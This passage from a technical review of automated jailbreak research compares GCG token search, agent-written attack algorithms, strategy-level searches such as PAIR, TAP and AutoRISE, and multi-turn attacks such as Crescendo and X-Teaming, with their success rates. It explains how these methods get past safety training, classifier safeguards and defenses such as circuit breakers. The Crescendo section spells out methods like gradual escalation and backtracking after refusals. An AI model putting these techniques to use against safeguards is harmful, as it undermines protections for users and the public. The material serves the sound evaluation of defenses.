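Li, Guo and colleagues' figures also show that a search can get the target phrase without getting a harmful answer. Their improved attack got the exact phrase on 87% of requests but a harmful answer, by HarmBench's judge, on only 68%. So on at least 19% of requests, the model produced the phrase but no harmful answer. For ordinary GCG, that share was at least 16%. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports the same problem with a random search that doesn't use gradients. When the suffix was long, the model often began with the desired word and then wrote nothing that the judge considered harmful.

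GCG also discards suffixes that would have worked. Its loss adds up the losses of all the tokens in the target phrase, although the first token largely decides whether the model refuses. For example, with a ten-token phrase, suffix A might have a loss of 3.0 on the first token and 0.02 on each of the other nine, while suffix B has a loss of 0.4 on every token. GCG would prefer A because its total is 3.18 and B's is 4.0, even though B makes the first token much more likely.

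| | Loss on first token | Total loss | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 3.0 | 3.18 | 5% |
| Suffix B | 0.4 | 4.0 | 67% |

GCG keeps A because its total is lower. But with A the model will almost certainly begin with something else, probably an apology. With B it will usually begin by agreeing, and it may then comply in words other than the target phrase.

Liao and Sun found this pattern in suffixes that failed despite a low loss. They then compared the usual procedure, which submits only the suffix with the lowest loss, to one that submits every candidate sampled during the run. On 30 requests to the Llama 2 chat model, the ASR per request rose from 20% to 77%. Part of that increase may come from judging errors, because the second procedure checks a huge number of answers per request and needs only one apparent success. A later comparison on 100 other requests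 is less prone to this problem because it used at most 257 suffixes per request, which Liao and Sun had optimized on several requests together. The ASR still rose from 39% to 94%. GCG had found most of the attacks it needed, but selecting by lowest loss missed many that a person reading the replies would have noticed.

An attack can get worse as its loss falls. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on closed ones. Its success on the closed models rose during the first half of the run and fell during the second, while the loss kept falling slightly. The suffix was overfitting to the four open models.

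### Defenses that flatten the loss

GCG can only make progress if some candidates score better than others. A defense could push the probability of the target phrase down to about $10^{-12}$ for any suffix. The loss would be close to 27.6 for every candidate, so choosing the best of 512 would be nearly the same as choosing at random. GCG would fail, but the model might still give the harmful answer after a different opening or in response to a reworded request.

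GCG broke circuit breakers far more often once Geisler and colleagues replaced its fixed target phrase with a different score. R2D2, another defense, stopped GCG on plain requests but did not stop programs that reworded those requests.

Sometimes GCG can find the weakness, but not at its standard settings. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies defenses on the deliberately simple task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple". Against models with adversarial training, GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps to find an attack easily. One successful setup used 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, compared with the defaults of 20 and 500. Another used 3,000 steps and began from a plain, hand-written instruction instead of the usual row of punctuation marks. A hand-written start puts the search in a region it would be unlikely to reach by swapping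 tokens. Anyone who ran GCG only at its defaults could easily have concluded that these models were safe, when attacks on them were only harder to find.

### Testing algorithms on problems with known solutions

When an attack fails, either no working input exists or the algorithm didn't find it, and you can't tell which from the attack success rate. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, a month before GCG appeared. They had tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, produce a short toxic phrase. They used two leading algorithms, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose up to 30 tokens. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time.

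To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the algorithms were weak, the researchers built problems they knew had a solution. They used GPT-2, an old model without safety training, because it was small enough to run a great many times. They put short token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages, testing up to a million when there were too many to try them all, and recorded which token the model produced next. After the name "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama", but an earlier open bracket can make it produce a closing bracket instead. They chose rare outputs like this, with a probability of about one in a million, as targets. They then gave each algorithm the passage and the target, and it had to find any token sequence that produced the target. In some versions of the test, the algorithm could use several times as many tokens as the known solution.

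| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by design, since it produced the problems. ARCA missed almost nine in ten, even though every problem had a solution and no defense was in place.

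The test also shows how little a failed attack reveals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a working attack on some model exists, then runs an algorithm that finds existing solutions 11.1% of the time, and it fails. The chance that an attack exists is now

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.889}{0.5\times 0.889+0.5}\approx 47\%$$

so the failure has hardly changed anything. If the algorithm found 90% of existing solutions, the same failure would bring the chance down to 9%. A low ASR is evidence of a strong defense only to the extent that the attack would have succeeded against a weak one.

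The test has limits as a model of jailbreaking. Carlini and colleagues deliberately made solutions rare, while Liao and Sun's results suggest that working suffixes can be plentiful, so ARCA's 11.1% may underestimate its success in real attacks. Carlini and colleagues expected it to be an overestimate, because GPT-2 is easier to attack than a model with safety training. They also didn't test GCG, which did not exist yet.

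Carlini and colleagues had other evidence that the weakness existed. Some open models accept images as well as text, and images can be changed in tiny steps, so gradient attacks work well on them. Image attacks succeeded every time on all four systems tested, including some built on Vicuna. This didn't prove that any text could have the same effect, because the numbers an image produces inside the model need not match those of any token. Carlini's group conjectured that a better text algorithm would succeed.

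The GCG results largely confirmed this. Zou and colleagues compared four algorithms on 100 harmful requests and on 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. The table shows each algorithm's success rate on each set.

| Algorithm | Exact strings, Vicuna 7B | Exact strings, Llama 2 7B | Requests, Vicuna 7B | Requests, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
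| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

AutoPrompt and GCG are nearly the same algorithm. Both tested 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, but AutoPrompt chooses one token position before each step and tries swaps only there, while GCG considers swaps at every position. This difference raised the success rate for making Llama 2 output an exact target string from 3% to 57%. A designer who had seen only AutoPrompt's result would have greatly overestimated Llama 2's resistance to attack.

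### What coding agents got out of the existing algorithms

Researchers published dozens of variants of GCG over the next three years. *Claudini* (March 2026, with different figures in a later version) tested whether AI agents that write and run code could still improve on them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received the code and results of 33 existing methods. Without writing any attack strings itself, it wrote a new algorithm to search for them, ran it on a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

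One set of runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that works as a classifier safeguard. An attack succeeded if it made the safeguard pass a harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best existing method succeeded on 47.5% and the best new one on 80%. A second, independent run produced an algorithm that reached 75%, so the result wasn't luck. The best existing method failed on 21 of the 40 requests, and the best new one succeeded on at least 13 of those with the same access and budget. Most of the existing method's failures therefore came from its algorithm rather than from limits on access or budget.

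In these runs the agent had developed its algorithms against the safeguard itself. In the other main result, agents developed algorithms on unrelated small models and an abstract task, and the researchers then tried them on MetaSecAlign, the defense that trains a model to ignore instructions inside data. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best new algorithms succeeded in 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after extensive tuning. Making a model output one word is much easier than getting an agent to carry out a bank transfer, so the 100% doesn't mean that MetaSecAlign is useless in practice.

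In the abstract task, the algorithm must find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten random tokens. This problem also has a known solution in principle, because the input can instruct the model to repeat the ten tokens. Any loss that remains at the end is therefore a failure of the search. The table gives the average remaining loss on new targets, where lower is better.

| Algorithm | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Average of five models |
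|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Best existing method, standard settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-written method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The best existing method at standard settings builds on Li, Guo and colleagues' corrected gradient. Tuning alone brought plain GCG almost level with it, so on this task, three years of published improvements helped about as much as choosing GCG's settings well. The agent-written method did far better on Qwen but worse than plain GCG on Llama 2, even though the agent had developed it partly on Llama 2.

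Only one agent, built on GPT-5.5, exploited the easy solution of putting the target in the starting text. It found this solution within eight attempts, and its loss on new Qwen targets fell to 0.04. The researchers left this version out of the main comparison because it solved the task without improving the search. It also did worse than the tuned existing methods against MetaSecAlign. But the existing algorithms finished with a high loss on most models, even though every starting point was at most 15 swaps away from a near-perfect input that a person could describe in one sentence.

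*Claudini* reports that its agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. They produced no fundamentally new kind of algorithm, and their few original ideas were largely ways to get a stuck search moving again. They also relied heavily on earlier human work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with GCG alone, its best loss on the development targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. If recombining known parts gains this much, the published algorithms performed well below what their own ideas allowed, and the success rates that designers measured with them were also well below what was possible. *Claudini* therefore proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defense.

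In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that gradient attacks were still unreliable, and they generally recommended attacks that work directly with text. *Claudini* makes gradient attacks look considerably stronger, but its algorithms still need the target model's gradients and a target phrase fixed in advance.

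## What changes when an algorithm searches over strategies?

Token-level search changes a message one word fragment at a time, so it can rarely turn one coherent story into another. Strategy-level search uses a language model to write the whole message, so it can switch from a detective story to a school exam in a single step. It is then limited mainly by the range of approaches the attacking model can generate. With a strong attacking model and a useful score, these searches perform nearly as well as a skilled individual, but they rely mostly on approaches that people had already published.

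### What each method keeps from earlier tries

A strategy-level attack gets each new message from a language model that has read about earlier ones:

$$x_{t+1}\sim q\big(\,\cdot\mid (x_1,r_1,s_1),\dots,(x_t,r_t,s_t)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th message, $r_i$ is the target's reply, $s_i$ is a score, and $q$ is the attacking model's probability distribution over next messages. Two messages with no words in common can be one step apart in this search. But each candidate requires a call to a language model, so the searches are short. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) allowed at most 25 tries per request, far fewer than GCG makes.

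The methods differ mostly in what they save and show to the attacking model. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, April 2026) sorts automated attacks by whether they search over token strings, prompts, written descriptions of strategies, or the code of the attack program itself. The paper's own method, AutoRISE, changes the code.

| Method | What it proposes | How it scores | What it remembers |
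|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A rewritten prompt | A judge model grades the target's reply | Earlier prompts, replies and grades for the same request |
| TAP | Several rewrites of each prompt it has kept | A judge model grades the target's reply | The history of each branch |
| Rainbow Teaming | A variation on a stored prompt | A judge model compares it with the stored prompt of the same kind | The best prompt of each kind |
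| AutoDAN-Turbo | A prompt built on stored strategies | A judge model grades the target's reply | Strategies, described in words, from earlier requests |
| AutoRISE | A change to the attack program | Success rate of the program's prompts, plus their variety and coverage | The current program and written notes |

PAIR follows a single line of rewrites. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) points out that the target never sees the earlier rewrites because each one starts a new conversation, so the attacker can improve its wording but can't continue from an earlier answer. TAP follows several lines at once, so one bad opening idea doesn't use up all its queries. Panfilov and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP with a persuasion attack and a conversation attack at the same number of queries, and TAP did best overall.

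Rainbow Teaming uses *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of the best candidates overall. In a hypothetical example, fake system notices score 6 out of 10 against some defense and polite requests from a colleague score 4. A search that keeps only its ten best candidates will soon hold ten fake system notices, and it will be stuck if no notice can score above 6. A search that also keeps the best polite request can continue to improve that request, which may eventually score 10.

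PAIR and TAP start from nothing on every request, whereas Panfilov and colleagues note that a person who finds a trick on one request will try it on the next. AutoDAN-Turbo imitates this with its library of strategies. Remembering strategies doesn't guarantee a better attack, since TAP did better than AutoDAN-Turbo in a direct comparison by Havaei and colleagues (2025), which Panfilov and colleagues cite.

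### Why pass or fail is not enough

The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo combines several of these ideas. It keeps its candidates in separate pools, called islands, and stores the best ones in a grid sorted by length and diversity, one per cell. In each round, a controller picks some of the best past attempts and some random ones. It passes these and their scores to the *mutator*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest thinking budget, which writes eight new injections. The target runs on each one, and a *critic* model grades the result from 1 to 10. The mutator also gets written feedback, such as the target's output. The limit of 800 queries allows about 100 rounds.

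Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single pool instead of islands. The island version did better in a few settings, but the researchers don't think the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much and consider the score more important.

With a pass-or-fail score, every failed candidate gets the same score, so the search is close to random until a candidate succeeds. A graded score can reduce the number of tries by separating better failures from worse ones.

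Suppose that an injection works only if it has three features. It must seem to come from a trusted sender, give a reason that fits the user's task, and avoid wording that a filter would catch. Each new candidate has a 1 in 10 chance ($p=0.1$) of getting each missing feature right. With a pass-or-fail score, all three have to appear together, which takes $1/p^3=1{,}000$ tries on average. If a critic can recognize each feature and the search keeps the ones it has, the average is

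$$\frac{3}{p}-\frac{3}{1-(1-p)^2}+\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^3}\approx 18$$

Real critics make mistakes, and features of a message are rarely so separate, so 18 is a best case.

A result from Panfilov and colleagues seems to contradict this. They ran PAIR with two small attacking models and changed only the judge that graded the replies. Better judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt. But when the researchers tested all 25 prompts for each request, the share of requests where at least one prompt worked hardly changed, so better judges had not helped the attacker write better prompts. This is probably because PAIR's attacker sees the target's replies, which already show whether the target refused flatly or nearly complied. In Nasr and colleagues' search, the grade also determines which candidates survive. A run of 25 tries by a small model may also be too short for better grading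 to help.

### Where the searches run out of ideas

Even with a graded score, Nasr and colleagues' search usually stalled after 100 to 200 queries, or roughly 12 to 25 rounds. Its strategies included encodings, other languages, formats such as computer code and poems, and disguises such as fake system logs. None of them looked completely new to the researchers.

AutoRISE attempts to get further by changing the program that writes the attacks. A coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the latest results, guesses why the score moved, edits the program and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score went up and otherwise undoes it. It also writes down what it learned, and it can consult these notes in later cycles. The score is

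$$S=0.6\,r+0.1\,(d+n+c_{\text{harm}}+c_{\text{target}})$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models count as successful. The other terms reward prompts that differ from each other ($d$) and from recent ones ($n$), and successes across many kinds of harm and many target models. An edit that raised the success rate by 5 percentage points but lowered $d$ by 0.4 would lose more than it gained, and the agent would undo it.

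Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to rewrite the program helped. They ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The rates are shares of attempts.

| What the agent could change | Best cycle | Average of cycles 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 83% | 64% |
| Anything in the program | 85% | 79% |

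Adding templates accounts for nearly all the improvement in the best cycle. Full freedom mainly kept the success rate high for longer. Without full freedom, the agent added seven techniques, but each made the prompts more novel for only a cycle or two. Gautam and colleagues treat this as proof that a wider search space finds better attacks. That is plausible, but they ran each version only once, on a single target, so some of the difference could be luck.

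In its main runs, the agent invented little. Against four moderately protected models, 90% of its successes used three techniques that the researchers put in the starting program. Against the better protected GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, those techniques worked in only 1 to 2% of attempts, and the agent switched to two others, which produced 97% of its successes there. One hides the request in a cipher that the target learns from examples. The other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the request. Panfilov and colleagues call both techniques inventions, but their reference list includes earlier papers on both ideas, and the agent's standing instructions contained a list of known techniques and hints for attacking leading models. The agent did work out which technique suited which model.

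Gautam and colleagues then collected 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them to 11 models. The prompts from the harder run succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, while the best older prompt collections reached 1.4% and 11.0%. This comparison favors AutoRISE, because the agent had developed its prompts on those two models and the researchers sent the older prompts unchanged. GPT-5.2 is a fairer test because the agent had not used it to develop its prompts. On that model, the harder run's prompts succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best older collection. The same three judges guided the search and graded the final results, so any judging errors that the agent had learned to exploit would count as successes.

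The two runs together cost $116 and took about 15 hours. Each successful prompt cost about 7 cents in the easier run and 29 cents in the harder one. At that price, a developer can repeat the search for every new defense, which would be far too expensive with human red-teamers.

### Stronger models make stronger attackers

Safety training often makes a capable model refuse to attack other models, so earlier studies typically used weak models with little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples until they no longer refused. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful behaviors from HarmBench and measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. An attacker's average success rate across targets rose almost linearly with its score. Scores in social sciences such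 as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

They describe the capability gap between an attacker with exam score $a$ and a target with exam score $t$ as

$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and for the median target they fit

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

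The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. By this formula, it would break 31% of behaviors on a target with the same score and 9% on a target that scored 80%. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, who would break 64% of behaviors on the 80% target but only 11% on a target that scored 95%. They therefore expect human red-teaming to become less effective as models improve.

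The formula is better evidence about attacking models than about people. Most of the red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study had no university-level background in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They would probably score far below 89.8% on such an exam, yet they broke defenses that stopped nearly every program. The formula is also less certain for targets than for attackers. For any one target, $t$ is fixed, so the fit shows only that more capable attackers do better. The claim that more capable targets resist better comes from comparing different models, and newer models usually have newer safety training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of it.

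A model can also be capable in general without being good at attacking. In mid-2025, Hagendorff and colleagues gave a single set of instructions to four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and let each one talk to nine target models for ten turns. The test used 70 harmful requests. An attack succeeded only if the target gave detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, according to three judge models. The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker broke at least one target and, for four of the targets, the share on which at least one attacker broke that target.

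| Attacker | Broke any target | Target | Broken by any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests worked for at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs. It is a poor guide to any particular target, since Claude 4 Sonnet complied with only two requests. No target gave fully harmful answers to more than 4.3% of direct requests, so the attackers clearly helped, although they also had many more tries.

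Qwen3 235B, though large and capable, kept revealing its plans to the target and sometimes mistakenly tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often refused to continue once it recognized that it had succeeded. Conversely, the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula may miss such cases, but add that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones.

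### Why PAIR did so badly in 2024

PAIR writes fluent English, as people do, but in Li and colleagues' study it broke only 13 of 240 behaviors on circuit breakers (RR) and 14 on latent adversarial training (LAT). They ran it at HarmBench's default settings and didn't investigate why it failed. With the same settings it broke 71 behaviors on DERTA, so the low counts on RR and LAT were partly due to those defenses. But PAIR was also weak against the underlying model, breaking only 30% of requests on Llama 3 8B with no added defense in Hu and colleagues' later tests.

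The best-supported cause is a weak attacking model. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger one would have broken more behaviors, but they didn't test RR or LAT. Their formula can't estimate a stronger attacker's success against these defenses either, because they fitted it without Llama 3 8B, the model both defenses were built on. It was one of four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted.

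The effect of an attacker's reluctance is harder to judge. Panfilov and colleagues removed reluctance from every attacker, so their results don't show how much it weakens attacks. The behavior of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B shows that it can spoil an attack, but nobody measured its effect on PAIR against these defenses.

How much a larger budget helps depends on how often the attacker repeats ideas. Independent tries would steadily raise the share of behaviors broken, but the hundredth rewording of one idea adds very little. Nasr and colleagues' search and the template version of AutoRISE both slowed down in this way. None of these studies varied PAIR's budget on RR or LAT, so either a small budget or repeated ideas could explain its low rates there.

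PAIR also had no memory from one behavior to the next. Li and colleagues used at least six red-teamers per defense, so one person could have worked on around 40 behaviors and reused whatever worked. This probably helped people a lot, but a stored list of strategies may not help a program as much, since TAP beat AutoDAN-Turbo, which keeps such a list, in Havaei and colleagues' comparison.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, which succeeded every time against circuit breakers, changed nearly all of these things at once. Its attacking model had no safety training, made at least 160 attempts per target and learned from one session to the next. The result shows that a program that writes fluent text can succeed where PAIR failed, but it doesn't show which change mattered most.

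### What is left of the human lead

A strong attacking model removes most of one person's advantage over one program, at least when someone else has already set the goal. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the search did nearly as well as the best individual. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable attacking models matched experienced red-teamers. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red beat the average human competitor by a wide margin.

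The crowd in Nasr and colleagues' competition beat the search by a larger margin, but some of that margin probably came from having hundreds of separate starting points.

People also still seem to be ahead in finding new kinds of attack. Panfilov and colleagues list attacks over several messages, past-tense requests and splitting up a harmful text as ideas that came from people rather than automated methods. Hagendorff and colleagues likewise saw little creativity from automated attackers beyond the persuasion techniques in their instructions. Each new idea gives people only a temporary advantage, because a program can use it once someone publishes it.

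But new ideas can't explain much of the human lead in 2024. Li and colleagues' red-teamers assigned every successful jailbreak to one of seven broad tactics, which the company had developed over dozens of commercial projects. Most of their success must have come from choosing a known tactic and adapting it well. Programs can improve at this too. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) had an agent run an existing conversation attack and remove failed messages from the target's view. The attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 200 HarmBench behaviors rose from 65% to 76%. PAIR could not have used this approach in 2024 because it had to succeed in a single message.

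## How much of the human advantage comes from using several turns?

The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study could hold a conversation with the model, while all six automated attacks had to succeed with one message. A *turn* is one message from the user together with the model's reply. Turns could explain the human lead, because defenders had mostly trained and tested their models on single messages. But a conversation also gives an attacker more attempts, and it produces text that may work just as well when pasted into one long message. Later experiments partly separate these effects and show that the turns themselves explain rather little of the lead.

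### Choosing a message and choosing a policy

A single-turn attacker chooses one input $x$. If $M(\cdot\mid x)$ is the target's probability distribution over replies, and a judge $c(r,y)$ returns 1 when the reply $r$ achieves the harmful aim $y$, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(r,y)\big]$$

A multi-turn attacker chooses a *policy* $\pi$, which is a rule that maps the conversation so far to the next message $q_t$. Let $H_{t-1}$ be all the messages and replies before turn $t$, and let $T$ be the largest number of turns. The problem is then

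$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le T}\, c(r_t,y)\Big],\qquad q_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1}),\quad r_t\sim M(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},q_t)$$

The single-turn problem is the case $T=1$, so the best multi-turn attack is at least as good as the best single-turn one, and it can be much better. The model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so an attacker can have it write some background and then refer back to that. After a refusal, the attacker can reword the message or approach the subject from another angle. The attacker can also spread the harmful aim across several messages, which defeats a filter that reads one message at a time.

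An attacker who starts a new conversation for every message, as PAIR does, gets some of these benefits too. The attacker learns as much from the replies as in a single conversation. The only difference is that the target doesn't see the earlier exchanges $H_{t-1}$, so $r_t\sim M(\cdot\mid q_t)$. Measuring what turns contribute therefore requires comparing a conversation with an equal number of separate attempts. Comparing it with one attempt mixes the effect of the target seeing the history with the effect of the attacker having more replies to learn from.

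### What the turn counts show

Li and colleagues let attackers use as many turns as they wanted. Of the successful submissions, 91.62% on HarmBench and 85.7% on hazardous biology took more than one turn. The 537 multi-turn jailbreaks they published contain 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 each.

If the same share held for every defense, people needed only one message for about 10 of the 124 behaviors they broke on circuit breakers (RR). PAIR broke 13, so by this rough estimate, people limited to one message would have had no lead over PAIR.

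That count is only a minimum, however, because people who know they can continue often open with something harmless. They would write a very different first message if it were the only one. The count also doesn't show that the earlier turns helped. If a model refuses two messages and complies with the third, the jailbreak is counted as taking three turns, even if the third message would have worked on its own. Only one of the seven tactics in Li and colleagues' list depends entirely on having several turns. In that tactic, a series of harmless-looking messages adds up to a harmful request.

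### Crescendo

An automated multi-turn attack already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code was not yet available. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named it Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It looks for a series of small steps from an innocent question to the harmful goal. Each message asks for slightly more than the model has just written and refers to the model's own words where it can, so the attacker never has to write anything harmful.

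Russinovich and colleagues first tested this attack by hand, on ten tasks and seven systems of the time, including ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Claude 3. They allowed themselves up to four attempts per task and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though a separate output filter then blocked the result in two of these. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and resent it. This is called *backtracking*. It removes the refusal from the conversation and lets the attacker try again without losing the earlier context.

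In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) had GPT-4 write the attack messages for 50 harmful requests. They report the average success rate and the share of requests on which an attack succeeded at least once.

| Attack | What the target sees | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Separate messages | 40.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% | 80.0% |
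| Many-shot | One long message full of invented examples | 37.0% | 86.0% | 35.4% | 88.0% |
| Contextual Interaction | A conversation planned in advance | 35.6% | 82.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |
| Chain of Attack | A conversation | 22.0% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Crescendo | A conversation | 56.2% | 98.0% | 82.6% | 100.0% |

Crescendo did best on both models, but the other two conversation attacks did worse than PAIR on average against GPT-4. Having several turns was therefore not enough, and how the attacker used them mattered more.

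In a small experiment on Llama 2 70B, Russinovich and Salem used three messages to lead the model toward writing a paragraph with a swear word in it. The last message referred to the word only by a pronoun, and the model complied 99.9% of the time. Without the first message, compliance fell to 17.3%. When they kept the whole history but the last message mentioned the word instead of using a pronoun, compliance fell below 1%. The history greatly increased compliance, but mainly because it let the attacker leave the objectionable part out of the final request.

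Crescendo also works on RR, the defense where the human lead had looked so striking. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated Crescendo against RR 20 times on each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per run. It succeeded in 54.2% of runs. In RR's own evaluation, single-turn attacks that it had not been trained on succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

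People had broken RR on 51.7% of 240 behaviors, while the program's rate is a share of runs on ten objectives. The program seems to have closed the gap, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The program's judge also made mistakes, so Bullwinkel and colleagues manually carried out the five attacks they went on to study. RR can also be broken with single messages, as Hu and colleagues' inpainting attack did on 92 of 100 requests.

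### X-Teaming

Crescendo keeps to one general approach, while *X-Teaming*, the source of the training conversations mentioned earlier, also searches over different approaches. A planning model writes up to 50 plans for each harmful behavior, each with an invented persona, a setting and a route from a neutral topic to the goal. A second model conducts the conversation, and a third rates every reply from 1 to 5. If the rating falls, the program rewrites the last message several times until the rating recovers. If the plan ends before the turn limit, the planner extends it. The attack succeeds as soon as any reply scores 5.

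The table shows *X-Teaming*'s figures for the share of HarmBench test behaviors on which each attack succeeded. CodeAttack is a single-message attack that uses computer code.

| Target | PAIR | CodeAttack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.7% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 84.9% |

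X-Teaming also succeeded on 98.1% of behaviors against DeepSeek V3 and 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been released only weeks earlier. Human red-teamers would be happy with these rates, although none of these targets had the defenses that Li and colleagues tested. CodeAttack beat Crescendo on two of the four targets using a single turn.

X-Teaming also varied its settings one at a time against a Llama 3 8B model with extra training on multi-turn attacks. With ten plans per behavior and no rewriting, the success rate rose from 19.5% at two turns to 92.7% at eight, then fell to 87.8% at ten. X-Teaming takes this as proof that several turns are essential, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a plan meant to move slowly from a neutral topic to a harmful one may not get there in two turns. The 19.5% is therefore probably a poor guide to how well an attack designed for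 two turns would do.

The other settings point to a different explanation. At seven turns the rate was 70.7%, so the eighth turn appears to have added 22 points. Staying at seven turns and allowing one rewrite per message also brought the rate to 92.7%. Staying at seven turns and going from ten plans to 40 brought it to 97.6%. Every one of these changes gives the program more replies to look at, and any one of those replies can count as a success. (The rates are all multiples of 1/41, so the test set seems to have had 41 behaviors, and the drop from eight turns to ten is a matter of two of them.)

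### How tries can look like conversation

The formula for repeated tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, also applies to the $k$ replies in a conversation. Suppose each message has a $p=10\%$ chance of working, and earlier messages don't make later ones more likely to work. A ten-message conversation then succeeds 65% of the time, but so would ten separate messages, each in a fresh chat. Comparing a single message with a whole conversation therefore overstates how much conversation helps the attacker.

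For the Claude models, X-Teaming used its full budget of 50 plans with ten turns each, which allows 500 replies before any rewriting. With that many replies, a 0.5% chance of success per reply is enough for an overall success rate of 92%.

The budget may also explain why *X-Teaming* reports two different success rates against a Llama 3.1 model trained on the paper's own attack conversations, 22.6% in the text and 52.2% in a table. The table's figure comes from the full budget, and the text's probably comes from the standard one. The 20.8% average given earlier for multi-turn attacks on that model uses the lower figure. With the higher one, the average would be 35.6%.

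Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of budgets directly in *MT-JailBench*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested the defense that turns text into images.) They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviors, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 messages, then with at most ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows three of the attacks. ActorBreaker builds its conversations around real or invented people and can switch between them.

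| Attack | GPT-4o, large budget | GPT-4o, small | GPT-5, large | GPT-5, small | Llama 3 8B, large | Llama 3 8B, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% | 76.6% | 45.3% |
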